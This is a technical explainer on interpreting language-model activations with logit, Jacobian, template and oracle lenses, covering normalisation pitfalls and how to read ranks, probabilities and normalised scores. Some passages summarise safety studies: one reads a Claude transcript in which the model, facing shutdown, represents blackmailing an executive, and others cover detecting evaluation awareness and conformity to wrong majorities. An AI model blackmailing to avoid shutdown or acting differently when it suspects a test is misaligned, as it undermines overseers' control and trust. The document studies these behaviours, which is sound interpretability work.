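Some models adjust their logits after multiplying by W_U. A few add a constant to each token's logit, and the readout should then include it. Gemma-2, a family of open Google models, applies a soft cap, which replaces each logit x with 30 tanh(x/30) and so keeps all logits between −30 and 30. Raw logits of 10 and 20 become about 9.6 and 17.5. Leaving out the soft cap doesn't change the tokens' ranks, but it makes their probabilities too extreme.

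Gemma-2 also stores its learned RMSNorm scale unusually, as an offset from 1. The model multiplies each normalised coordinate by 1 plus the stored weight, so a stored weight of 0 leaves the coordinate unchanged. Code that multiplies by the stored weight alone would set that coordinate to 0.

*JLence*, an open reproduction of the J-lens on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, avoids such mistakes by calling the model's own normalisation module and output matrix instead of reimplementing them. This approach also works both for models that reuse the embedding matrix as the unembedding matrix and for models that keep a separate one, such as Qwen2.5-7B.

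### The last-layer test

With no lens map applied, **the readout of the vector after the last layer must equal the model's own logits**. Any error in the normalisation, the unembedding or the soft cap should make the two differ. In *JLence*, the largest difference was 0.0 on all four models tested, including two from the Gemma-2 family.

Mosafer checked the last layer by cosine similarity, which was at least 0.99999 in all 60 runs of the main experiment. With lower-precision arithmetic it was still at least 0.9992, so exact equality is too strict a standard there. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so if an error doubled every logit, the similarity would still be 1 but the probabilities would be wrong. Comparing the logits themselves, with a small tolerance for rounding, is a better check.

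A common mistake with the Hugging Face library transformers is to normalise the last hidden state twice. Mosafer notes that version 5 returns this state with the final normalisation already applied. A loop that normalises every hidden state in the list therefore normalises the last one again. In the two-number example, this would change the last-layer logits of A and B from 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.68 and 1.55. On a plot, this would look like a sudden change of prediction in the last layer.

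Removing the normalisation from the loop to fix the mismatch makes the last layer match the model's logits but leaves every earlier layer wrong. The test should instead capture the last vector before the final normalisation and pass it through the same function as the other layers. *JLence* does this with hooks, small functions that copy activations while the model runs.

Mosafer solves this by making the normalised vector the target of the Jacobian. The derivatives then include the effect of the final normalisation, so the readout is W_U J h with no separate normalisation step. This lens differs somewhat from that of Gurnee and colleagues, who apply the actual normalisation to J h.

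The last-layer test doesn't check the lens's own matrices, which need separate tests. With the identity matrix in place of J, the J-lens code should reproduce the logit lens exactly, as it does in *JLence*. *JLence* also compares the effect the Jacobian predicts for a small change to the activation with the effect measured by running the model with that change. The two differed by 0.5% to 2.1%. On Gemma-2-9b, the change had to be ten times larger than on the smaller models, because rounding errors otherwise raised the difference to 7%.

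*JLence* contains one more check, which depends on how the code averages. A text of S tokens has S(S + 1)/2 pairs of a source position and an equal or later target position. At the last layer, a change affects only its own position, so the Jacobian is the identity for S of these pairs and zero for the rest. The average over all pairs is therefore 2/(S + 1) times the identity. For 128 tokens this factor is about 0.016, but it has practically no effect on the readout because the normalisation divides it out.

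The matrices must also come from the model being studied. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) studied the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-4-E4B, but the ready-made J-lens came from the base model. They refitted the lens on the instruction-tuned version and checked their code against the reference implementation on a shared model, where the results agreed to within 10⁻⁸.

### Vectors that are only part of an activation

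Researchers also use the unembedding matrix to interpret vectors that are not whole activations, such as a single layer's contribution, a steering vector (added to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour) or a dictionary feature (one of many directions into which a trained network decomposes activations). These vectors should not go through the normalisation on their own.

The reason is that the model normalises the sum of all contributions. In the example, suppose (7, 1) is the sum of (7, 0) from earlier layers and (0, 1) from the last one. The root mean square of the whole vector is 5, so the last layer's part becomes (0, 0.2) and adds 0.8 to token B's logit. Normalising (0, 1) by itself gives (0, 1.41), which seems to add 5.66. Normalising each contribution separately makes them all look equally large, so (0, 0.01) would also seem to add 5.66, although its real effect is about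 0.008.

The correct procedure is to divide the part by the root mean square of the whole vector from the same run, then apply the learned scale and W_U. The contributions add up to the model's actual logit, provided any learned bias is counted once. Datta and colleagues rely on this kind of additivity to attribute the preference for the correct count to the model's components, measuring that preference as the difference between the correct count's logit and the average logit of two wrong counts. The additivity holds only while the divisor stays fixed.

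A steering vector or dictionary feature does not come from a particular run, so there is no full residual vector from which to compute the normalization divisor. Multiplying it by W_U (after applying the learned scale and, for the J-lens, the Jacobian) still shows which tokens it promotes most. Softmax probabilities computed from it mean little, because they depend on the vector's length, which the researcher chose.

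Mosafer deals with this by comparing a direction with random ones of the same length. The direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Mosafer divides the size of this direction's effect on the vocabulary scores by the median effect of 64 random directions, so a value of 1 means the direction has a typical effect for its length. In the instruction-tuned version of SmolLM2-135M, a very small open model, the highest value was 2.79. Steering experiments did not support a causal interpretation of this measure.

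### From a concept to tokens

A lens scores tokens, so a researcher studying a concept has to decide which tokens count. Most vocabularies have separate tokens for "spider" with a leading space, "spider" without one, and "Spider" with a capital. Plurals, synonyms and translations add more. Long or rare words may have no token of their own and appear only as fragments.

Gurnee and colleagues used a list of 28 tokens to look for signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a scenario as a test. The list includes "fake", "fak", "fict", "mock", "Mock" and "simul". Some of the tokens are ambiguous out of context. For example, "bench" could be the start of "benchmark" or a seat. The researchers chose the list from tokens that had appeared in the top 20 on the same prompts. This was reasonable because they wanted to remove the corresponding directions and see how behaviour changed. But finding the listed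 tokens in those readouts would be weak evidence that the concept was present, because the list was made after looking at them.

Papers also differ in how they combine the tokens into one result. Trinley and colleagues add up the probabilities of synonyms in each language. Ni and Zou take the best rank among an entity's tokens. Both methods give a concept with more tokens more chances to appear, so a control has to account for the number of tokens.

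### The token protocol in "Silent Dissent"

Ni and Zou tested whether a model that adopts a majority's wrong answer still represents the fact behind its original answer. In one example, the model must name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The model first answers alone. Scripted participants then all give another answer, such as Rome, and the model answers again. The researchers look for "Spain" at the last token of the prompt, just before the second answer. They also look for the country behind the majority's answer and for a control country unrelated to the conversation.

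They convert each name into tokens by a fixed procedure. They keep words of at least three letters, except common ones such as "University" and "Republic", and take the first token of each remaining word. They then remove any token shared by two of the names being compared. If a name has no tokens left, they drop that case from that name's statistics. A name's rank is the best rank that any of its remaining tokens has in the full vocabulary.

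Suppose the three countries are South Korea, South Africa and the Czech Republic, and that each word is a single token:

| Role | Country | Words kept | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the model's original answer | South Korea | South, Korea | Korea |
| Behind the majority's answer | South Africa | South, Africa | Africa |
| Control | Czech Republic | Czech | Czech |

If "South" were kept and ranked 12th, both South Korea and South Africa would count as present, whichever one the model represented. With "South" removed, "Korea" might rank 40th and "Czech" 900th. Ni and Zou count a name as present if it ranks in the top 100, so this layer would score 1 for South Korea and 0 for the control, a difference of 1. They average this difference over a range of layers chosen in advance.

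The range always excludes the last layer, where the J-lens and the logit lens are identical. Including it would make the two lenses look more alike than they are, and would mix the model's output into a measure of what comes before it.

The procedure can still produce false hits because the first token of a long name may also begin many other words. The control name carries the same risk, and Ni and Zou draw it at random from the same category, so the errors should roughly cancel over many questions. When Qwen3.5-4B gave in, the original country or city appeared more often than the control by 0.85 with the J-lens and by 0.06 with the logit lens. Both lenses were scored on the same tokens, so the token rules are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

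### Concepts longer than one token

In Gurnee and colleagues' transcript about blackmail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. "Blackmail" is not a single token in the model's vocabulary, so the J-lens can show it only as "black". At one cell, the top entries include "black" and "ext", which could be the start of "extortion" or "extra".

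The researchers write the first of these as "black[mail]", with brackets around the part they supplied. This is a good convention because it lets readers judge the inference. Here the inference is well supported, since "leverage", "compromise" and "scandal" also appear while the model reads the emails about the affair. Without such words nearby, "black" would be weak evidence of blackmail. A phrase such as "prompt injection" is less of a problem because both words appear in the readout, though the reader still has to see that they belong together.

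The template lens avoids the problem by giving each word on its list a vector of its own. For a word w at a given layer, this vector is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average activation just before w, μ is the average over all the passages, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The score of w is the projection of the activation onto t_w, computed without the unembedding matrix.

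Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on 126 multi-step questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts, but it placed concepts in the top ten much less often as they got longer. Averaging its scores over a word's tokens did not help. The template lens did about equally well at every length, though slightly worse than the J-lens on single-token concepts.

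The template vectors also affected the model's answers. Replacing the vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake* changed the answer from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors of the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not have this effect.

The template lens is less reliable at the last layer, where the other lenses match the model's output. In transcripts where the model's next word was on the template lens's list, that word reached the top ten only 67% of the time. A few words also appear near the top in many transcripts where they are irrelevant, and the researchers removed them from the list. Each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, so the full list takes millions.

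To find phrases that nobody has listed in advance, Gurnee and colleagues trained an "oracle lens" on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One additional model proposes short phrases for an activation, and another converts each phrase into a vector to check how well the phrases together reconstruct the activation. On the blackmail emails, the lens produced "blackmail him by revealing". On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance of the activations, after a rescaling like that of the template lens. At most positions, the phrases read like a continuation of the text, but at some, typically punctuation and other delimiters, they read like a comment on the situation.

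## Ranks, probabilities and logits

A grid of readouts usually shows the top token and a single number in each cell. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that shows such grids to non-experts, lists the conventional choices for that number as probability, rank and entropy. The first grid in *interpreting GPT* used raw logits. The same readouts can show a steady trend on one of these scales and almost none on another, because each scale omits different information.

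### What the softmax discards

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. It multiplies each exponential in the softmax and their sum by the same factor, which cancels. If a vocabulary has only two tokens, and one layer gives them logits of 2 and 1 while a later layer gives them 12 and 11, both layers assign them probabilities of 73% and 27%. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting classifiers' probabilities, relies on this property.

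The model's predictions don't determine this constant. Adding the same vector to every row of W_U would change all the logits at a position by the same amount, leaving the predictions unchanged. But the amount would differ between layers, so a plot of raw logits against depth would change shape. In *interpreting GPT*, the logit of the top token tends to rise steadily with depth. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that the model is becoming more certain.

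Subtracting one token's logit from another's removes the constant, leaving the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the example, the difference is 1 at both layers, so the first token is about 2.7 times as likely as the second. Readers can therefore calculate logit differences from a paper that reports only probabilities.

### What rescaling does

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does change the probabilities. With five tokens and a factor of four, the effect is already large:

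| Rank | Logit | Probability | Logit × 4 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 43% | 8 | 86% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 26% | 6 | 12% |
| 3 | 1 | 16% | 4 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 10% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0 | 6% | 0 | 0.03% |

The first token's probability doubles, the last one's falls by a factor of about 200, and every rank stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), a study of this kind of rescaling, points out that it never changes a classifier's accuracy, because the top class stays the same. Any transformation that always gives a higher result for a higher score, including the softmax, preserves ranks. Gong and colleagues note that in a J-lens readout, RMSNorm divides all the logits in a cell by the same positive number, so this division does not change their order either.

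Comparisons between cells are less reliable. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier whose top class has a probability of 45% for image A and 40% for image B. Dividing all the logits by 0.3 raises these to 59% and 77%, which reverses the order of the images. B's top probability rises more because its other classes are all at 20%, while A has a second class at 40%. The order of two layers in a language model can reverse in the same way, so a claim that a word is "stronger" at layer 20 than at layer 12 because its probability is higher depends on the scale of the logits at each layer.

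| Change to a readout | Raw logits of two tokens | Difference between them | Their probabilities | Their ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to every logit | 5 higher | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply every logit by 4 | 4 times as large | 4 times as large | Usually different | Same |
| Raise the logit of a third token | Same | Same | Lower | Worse by at most one place |
| Use another normalisation scale or unembedding matrix | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

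The last row can matter a lot. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a J-lens fitted on the base version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, to three later versions. The researchers took readouts at layer 23 of 32 while the models worked through written additions. They did the last step of each readout twice, once with the later version's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix and once with the base model's.

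Just before a carried digit, the median rank of that digit in the last version was 49,591 with the version's own components and 2 with the base model's. Just before the result of the addition, the medians were 2 and 1, respectively. Each median comes from only 30 cases, which the researchers selected for their importance to the calculation, but the gap between 49,591 and 2 is too large to attribute to the sample. Ranks are not invariant to a change of matrix, because a different matrix changes the scores of different tokens by different amounts.

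### What a rank says about a probability

If a token has rank k, then k tokens, including itself, are at least as probable as it is. Their probabilities can't sum to more than 1, so **a token of rank k has a probability of at most 1/k**. Equivalently, a token with probability p has a rank of at most 1/p, so a token with a probability above 50% must rank first.

These bounds are wide. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a token at rank 10 has nearly 10% of the probability if the top ten tokens share almost all of it evenly, but only about 0.002% if all 50,000 tokens are almost equally likely. It can have even less if the top token has nearly all the probability.

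One of the additions in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* contains the step "8+1 (carry) = 9". At the position just before the 1, the five most probable tokens in the J-lens readout are all variants of the word "carry", and the top one has a probability of 7.4%. The digit 1 ranks 82nd, with 0.056%. From the rank alone, a reader could infer only that the probability was at most 1.2%, and from the probability alone, only that the rank was no lower than 1,785th. At the position just before the result, the digit 9 ranks first, with 85%.

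The first of these readouts shows what kind of token comes next, but not which digit. A reader might think the digit was close to being the top prediction if given only its rank of 82, or absent if given only its probability of 0.056%.

### Why a lens probability is not the model's confidence

The final normalisation removes the length of an activation. Doubling every number in the vector also doubles its root mean square, so RMSNorm returns practically the same result. Two activations that differ only in length therefore get practically the same probabilities from the logit lens and the J-lens. The tuned lens is a partial exception because it adds a learned constant that does not grow with the activation.

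The activation's direction relative to the rows of W_U and the normalisation's learned scale determine the spread of the probabilities. In the earlier example with two numbers, the vector (7, 1) gives tokens A and B logits of 0.7 and 0.8, so B gets 52%. The vector (1, 7) has the same length, but its logits are 0.1 and 5.6, so B gets 99.6%.

Researchers who need the activation's length can skip the normalisation and take the dot product of the activation and a token's J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues use either this score or the cosine similarity, which discards the length, to test whether a single concept exceeds a threshold.

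Some neurons adjust a model's output confidence through the final normalisation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies these "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 and several other models of up to 7 billion parameters. The neurons add to the residual stream along directions that W_U maps almost to zero, which make up only about a dozen of the 768 directions in the smallest GPT-2. Adding along these directions hardly affects any logit directly, but it makes the vector longer, so the normalisation divides everything else by a larger number.

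For example, suppose a model with RMSNorm has a residual stream of three numbers, and W_U ignores the third. The vector (4, 2, 1) has a root mean square of 2.65, so the logits of two tokens are 1.51 and 0.76. If a neuron adds 7 to the third number, the root mean square doubles and both logits halve. The first token still ranks first, but its probability falls from 68% to 59%.

To test this mechanism in GPT-2, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value, once letting the normalisation's divisor change and once holding it fixed. Holding it fixed removed a substantial part of the effect on the model's loss for six entropy neurons, but made little difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. A lens applied to a middle layer leaves out the entropy neurons, so its probabilities don't include their adjustment.

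Studies of calibration across layers find a pattern that fits this. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, for example, 80% of them are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between probability and accuracy across groups of answers with similar probabilities. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) used the logit lens to measure this error at each layer on multiple-choice questions. In Phi-2, a small open model, accuracy on humanities questions stayed near the chance level of 25% in the early layers, began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off at layer 26. The calibration error rose between layers 25 and 28 and then fell until layer 31.

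Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) found the same rise and fall when models judged whether news articles were real or fake (*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*). The pattern appeared in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Both papers describe the models as briefly becoming overconfident and then correcting themselves.

The readouts don't fully support that description. No model in these studies outputs the distribution that the lens gives at layer 28, so the overconfidence is a property of the lens's prediction. It could arise simply because later layers have not yet reduced the spread of the logits. Joshi and colleagues have more direct evidence that the residual stream carries information about confidence. When they changed activations along a small set of directions, calibration improved without a loss of accuracy.

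A wrong answer also means different things at different depths. In the middle layers, Singh and colleagues often found an ordinary word at the top instead of A or B, the two possible answers. Accuracy there was close to zero, below the 50% expected from guessing between the letters, because the readout didn't contain an answer yet. They therefore also computed probabilities over the two letters alone, which is a sensible check when the possible answers are known in advance.

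*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) applies the output matrix at every layer in multilingual tests and reports that middle layers are better calibrated than the final layer, judged against the accuracy of the model's final answers. A lens probability can therefore help predict whether an answer is correct, but this needs to be tested for each model and task.

The path of a token's lens probability through the layers does not show how certain the model is. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used the tuned lens to track the probability of the token each model finally predicted, across five models and twelve datasets. The paths were largely similar for certain and uncertain outputs. A late rise in probability is therefore weak evidence that the model was uncertain.

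### Softmax values from the J-lens

The percentages in a J-lens readout add up to 100%, but they are not the probabilities of any event. The lens averages effects over present and later positions in many texts, then applies the softmax. Suppose a word has only one competitor, and an activation puts the word's logit 6 above the competitor's at one position and equal to it at another. The word's probabilities are 99.8% and 50%, which average 75%, but the average logit difference is 3, which the softmax turns into 95%. The J-lens value is therefore not the word's average probability over those positions, nor is it the probability that the word comes next. The J-lens is also the worst of the three lenses compared earlier at predicting the next token.

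The value doesn't measure the strength of the effect either. If an activation's effects nearly cancel out across texts, the averaged vector is short, and the final normalisation rescales it to the standard size. A word that the activation promotes weakly and inconsistently can then get the same 30% as a word that another activation promotes strongly everywhere.

According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, the J-lens on a transformer measures effects on log-probabilities, so its score reflects relative changes in probability. An increase of 0.1 in a log-probability multiplies the probability by about 1.1, which takes a word from 50% to 55% or from 0.01% to 0.011%. A word can therefore score highly while the model remains very unlikely to write it.

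Yan and colleagues describe the readout as an expectation over anticipated outputs and find in it both predictions of nearby tokens and concepts important to the text. Both kinds share a total probability of 100%, so the probability of "spider" could fall from 30% to 10% between two layers because the logit of "eight" has risen, even though the logit of "spider" hasn't changed.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the last layer specialises in calibrating next-token predictions. If so, a lens fitted without that layer, as theirs usually is, misses some of the calibration needed to treat its probabilities as forecasts.

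Words within a cell can still be meaningfully compared. If "spider" has 20% and "ant" 2%, the logit for "spider" is 2.3 higher under the average effect. A value near 100% means that one word's score is far above all others, which can be informative if similar prompts without the concept give much lower values. But it would be wrong to report a value of 85% as the model being "85% confident" of the word.

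### Choosing a scale for the question

Ranks are the natural choice for checking whether a concept appears in a readout at all, since they don't depend on the scale of the logits. Counting only rank 1 is usually too strict. In an example from *PatchLens*, the readout at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Yet copying the activation from that position into a prompt about the Colosseum changed the model's answer from Rome to Paris.

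*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that answer questions about images represent the right colour, material or shape even when they answer wrongly. Its rank-based method applies the logit lens to the model's image tokens and counts how many competing words, such as other colours, rank below the right one. This method identified the right attributes better than one that uses the right word's highest probability at any layer.

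This result supports using ranks, but the two methods also differ in other ways. Unlike the probability-based method, the rank-based one compares the word with its competitors and keeps a separate score for each layer. Either difference could account for some of the advantage.

Log-probabilities and logit differences are better for measuring the size of a change. Increases from 0.1% to 1% and from 5% to 50% are both tenfold, but the first is almost invisible on a plot of probabilities. When a token has an obvious alternative, the logit difference between the two is preferable because other tokens don't affect it.

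The Olmo study includes an addition, "6+8+1=15", in which the J-lens favours 14, the subtotal without the carried 1, just before the model reads the result. The probabilities for the base model and its three later versions are:

| Version | Probability of 14 | Probability of 15 | Gap in percentage points | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 36.8% | 7.5% | 29.3 | 1.59 |
| First later version | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6 | 1.06 |
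| Second later version | 2.8% | 1.1% | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Last version | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.8 | 0.92 |

In the last version, the lens still gives the subtotal, 14, a probability 2.5 times that of 15, compared with 4.9 times in the base model, although the gap in percentage points has almost disappeared. That gap shrank mostly because other tokens took a larger share of the probability. Logit differences still depend on the overall scale of the logits, so a comparison between layers should also check whether other logit differences grew or shrank by a similar factor.

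KL divergence and entropy describe whole distributions. KL divergence measures how far a readout is from the model's output or from another readout. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions, so a paper has to state that order. If the model gives two tokens 50% each and the lens gives them 99% and 1%, the divergence is 2.3 bits measured from the model's distribution and 0.9 bits measured from the lens's. The first is larger because it heavily penalises the lens for giving 1% to a token to which the model gives 50%.

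The Jensen–Shannon divergence does not depend on the order of the two distributions. It is the mean of their KL divergences from their average. The Olmo study used it to compare the readouts of successive versions over the entire vocabulary, a comparison in which neither version is the natural reference.

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. In the five-token example, multiplying the logits by four reduces the entropy from 2.0 bits to 0.7 without changing any rank. Low entropy in an intermediate readout means the lens's distribution is concentrated, but it doesn't show that the model is certain, for the same reasons as with a single probability.

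### Where ranks mislead

The meaning of a rank depends on the size of the vocabulary. Rank 100 is in the top 0.2% of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens but in the top 0.04% of BLOOM's vocabulary, which has more than 250,000. A token chosen at random is therefore five times as likely to be in the top 100 in GPT-2. The same rank cut-off is stricter for a model with a larger vocabulary and more lenient for one with a smaller vocabulary.

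Ranks also exaggerate small changes where many tokens have nearly the same logit. Suppose the logits of 50,000 tokens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Raising a token's logit by 0.1 moves it from about rank 25,000 to rank 23,000 in the middle of the curve, but only from about rank 10 to rank 7 near the top. A rise of two thousand places in the early layers may therefore reflect almost no change in the activation.

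Variants of one word can take up many of the top ranks. In the Olmo example, five forms of "carry" fill the top five ranks before the carried digit, so another concept can rank no higher than sixth even if it is the second most prominent. Before the result, "nine", "ninth" and "09" rank just below the digit 9. Grouping the variants and ranking the groups reduces this problem.

To list the concepts in an activation, Gurnee and colleagues look for a small set of J-lens vectors whose sum, with positive weights, best reconstructs it. Once "carry" is in the set, a second spelling with nearly the same vector adds little to the reconstruction, so the result is typically less repetitive than a list of the top-scoring tokens.

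Rank numbering can differ between implementations. The Olmo study defines a token's rank as one plus the number of tokens with a larger logit. Code that omits the "one plus" gives the top token rank 0, so "rank below 10" includes ten tokens instead of nine. Low-precision arithmetic can also give several tokens exactly the same logit. Under the study's definition, tied tokens share the best of the ranks they occupy, whereas a sorting function may order them arbitrarily.

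The arithmetic mean of a word's ranks depends mostly on the worst ones. If a word ranks first on nine prompts and 40,000th on the tenth, its mean rank is about 4,001. If the last rank were 20,000, the mean would fall by about half. The median is 1 in both cases. Averaging reciprocal or logarithmic ranks also limits the outlier's influence. But the median would still be 1 if the word ranked 40,000th on four of the ten prompts, so a paper should also give the share of prompts on which the word ranks within a stated cut-off.

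## Normalised scores: which reference, which formula

A raw logit depends on an arbitrary constant, and a lens probability depends on every other token in the vocabulary. Researchers therefore often report normalised scores, which rescale a word's readout against a reference. Readers can't interpret a normalised score unless the paper names that reference. For example, a score of 0.8 for "spider" could mean that the word has 80% of the probability shared by a short list of animals, or that it has reached 80% of its own highest probability, which might be one in a million.

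The table gives the usual formulas. In a given cell, x(w) is the logit of word w, p(w) is its lens probability and r(w) is its rank. V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Score | Formula | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | x(w) − x(v) | Another named token in the same cell |
| Candidate share | p(w) / sum of p over the candidates | A list of candidates in the same cell |
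| Standard score | (x(w) − mean of x) / standard deviation of x | The whole vocabulary in the same cell |
| Baseline-corrected log-probability | ln p(w) − average of ln p(w) over reference prompts | The same token at the same layer in other texts |
| Rank percentile | (V − r(w)) / (V − 1) | The order of the whole vocabulary |
| Peak-scaled probability | p(w) / highest p(w) at any layer | The same token at its best layer |

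### Logit differences between tokens and groups

A logit difference of 2 means that w is about 7.4 times as likely as v. This is not very informative if v is poorly chosen, because "spider" will score higher than "guitar" in almost any text about animals.

If there are several alternatives, the formula has to combine them. Datta and colleagues, for example, subtract the average logit of two wrong letter counts from the logit of the correct count. They treat a positive score as a preference for the correct count, but it shows only that the correct count's logit is above the average of the wrong ones. Suppose the correct count has a logit of 3 and the others have 4 and 0. The score is 3 − 2 = +1, yet the most likely of the three is a wrong count, with 72% of the probability among them compared with 27% for the correct count.

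In this example, their probability gap between the model's answer and the correct count is about 46 percentage points. They use the logit difference to track how evidence for the right answer builds up, and the probability gap to measure how far a wrong answer overrides it. The example supports their decision to report both.

A logit difference can also compare groups of words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues score whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises that someone is testing it. They take the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation", subtract the average for 100 unrelated words such as "guitar", and average the result over the workspace layers. Within a cell, each token's log-probability is its logit minus a number shared by all tokens. That number cancels in the subtraction, so the score is a difference between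 two average logits.

The neutral point of this score is near 1.0, not zero, because conversations and coding sessions from real use centre there. At 1.0, the two test-related words are already about 2.7 times as likely as the control words. The highest-scoring test suites are two to three units above that, a further factor of roughly 7 to 20. Of the 16 suites, 12 scored above the coding sessions but only 10 above the ordinary conversations. Without the figures for real use, a reader could easily take a score of 1 as a sign that the model recognised a test.

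Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried several references for a similar score. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its response whenever it recognised an evaluation, then tested whether J-lens readouts from before the sign could predict it. They computed 22 scores from lists of evaluation and deployment words, taking each list on its own, relative to control words, or relative to the other list. None predicted the sign consistently better than chance.

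Changing the reference therefore did not fix the readouts in this case. The lens may be part of the reason, because the researchers fitted it on the base model so that it would contain no information about the sign's new meaning.

### Shares within a candidate set

Suppose the only candidates are "spider" and "ant", and their lens probabilities in one cell are 0.0002 and 0.00005. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 80% and 20%. Another cell with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 gives the same shares, although the candidates' total probability is 0.025% in the first cell and 50% in the second. **A candidate share therefore needs the candidates' total probability reported beside it.**

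The share also depends on which candidates are on the list. Adding "crab", with a probability of 0.00075, lowers the share of "spider" from 80% to 20%, although the lens probability of "spider" doesn't change. With two candidates, the share contains the same information as the logit difference, so a share of 80% corresponds to a difference of ln 4, or about 1.4.

Candidate shares suit tasks with a fixed set of answers, and they can also show whether a model has settled on one of two interpretations. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a blend of two concepts' input embeddings and measured each concept's share of the activation's projection onto the two. A share near 0.5 means that neither concept dominates, but they may both be weak, since two tiny projections of equal size would also give 0.5.

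Some scores are shares of a set even though their names don't suggest it. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked models to silently count the characters in each line of a text. They looked at the cells where the top J-lens token was a number and reported how often it was the right one. For Claude Opus 4.5, this precision ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording of the instruction. The calculation excludes cells whose top token isn't a number, so a precision of 50% could come from one correct number out of two or from 500 out of 1,000.

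The size of the set can also cap the score. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studies function vectors, directions that make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, when added to its activations. Nadaf applies the logit lens to each vector and reports the share of the top 50 tokens that are correct outputs for the task. The task of giving a word's first letter has at most 26 correct outputs, so its share can't exceed 52% if each letter counts once. A task with 90 different outputs could reach 100%. To compare two tasks on this measure, readers need to know the highest share each could reach.

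### Standard scores across the vocabulary

A standard score is how many standard deviations a token's logit is above the average logit in the cell. Adding a constant to every logit or multiplying every logit by a positive number doesn't change the score. It therefore removes the differences in offset and scale that make raw logits hard to compare between layers.

The mean and standard deviation of the logits depend mostly on tokens that have nothing to do with the text. Suppose "spider" has a logit of 10 and the vocabulary has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so the standard score is 5. At another layer, a fifth of the vocabulary, made up of code fragments and rare symbols, has logits 10 lower. The mean falls to −2 and the standard deviation rises to about 4.5. The standard score of "spider" drops to 2.7, although it has the same logit and the same lead over every other animal.

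A standard score is also not a test of significance. If the logits followed a bell curve, only about 1 or 2 of 50,000 tokens would score above 4. Real readouts can have many more tokens far from the mean, which makes a score of 4 less remarkable. A paper should therefore also report the token's rank and whether it excluded any tokens from the mean and standard deviation.

Gurnee and colleagues use the shape of the whole distribution to decide whether a dictionary feature has a clear meaning in vocabulary terms. They apply the J-lens to the feature and calculate the excess kurtosis of the scores, which is the average fourth power of the standard scores, minus 3. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution and high when a few tokens score far above the rest. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a token with a standard score of 30 adds about 16 to the average, while one with a score of 10 adds 0.2.

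A feature for numeric limits had an excess kurtosis of 20.9, and its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages. A feature for the loop variable in a certain kind of code had an excess kurtosis of 0.3, and its top tokens had no apparent connection to its meaning. Features that promote the next word can also have high excess kurtosis, so the researchers set aside any feature whose top ten lens tokens included the actual next token in more than 10% of its strongest activations.

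### The same token on reference prompts

Some tokens score well at a given layer in almost any text, partly because of the lens's bias. Subtracting a token's average log-probability over reference prompts from its current log-probability removes this advantage. Suppose that at one layer, "the" usually has a probability of 5% and now has 6%, while "spider" usually has 0.001% and now has 0.5%. "The" is still more probable, but its corrected score is only ln 1.2, or about 0.18, compared with ln 500, or about 6.2, for "spider".

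The averages have to come from the same layer as the readout, because a token's usual probability changes with depth. They also have to cover enough prompts. If "spider" has a probability of 0.001% on nine reference prompts and one in a trillion on the tenth, the tenth alone makes the word's apparent increase in probability five times as large. Using the median log-probability instead of the mean would avoid this.

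In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) report a vocabulary ranking that could benefit from such a correction. For each of 31 languages, they found the direction in Qwen3-32B that separates the model's default assistant behaviour from role-play. They then ranked tokens by the inner product of this direction with each token's J-lens vector. Nouns related to assistance were at one end of the ranking and Chinese literary terms at the other.

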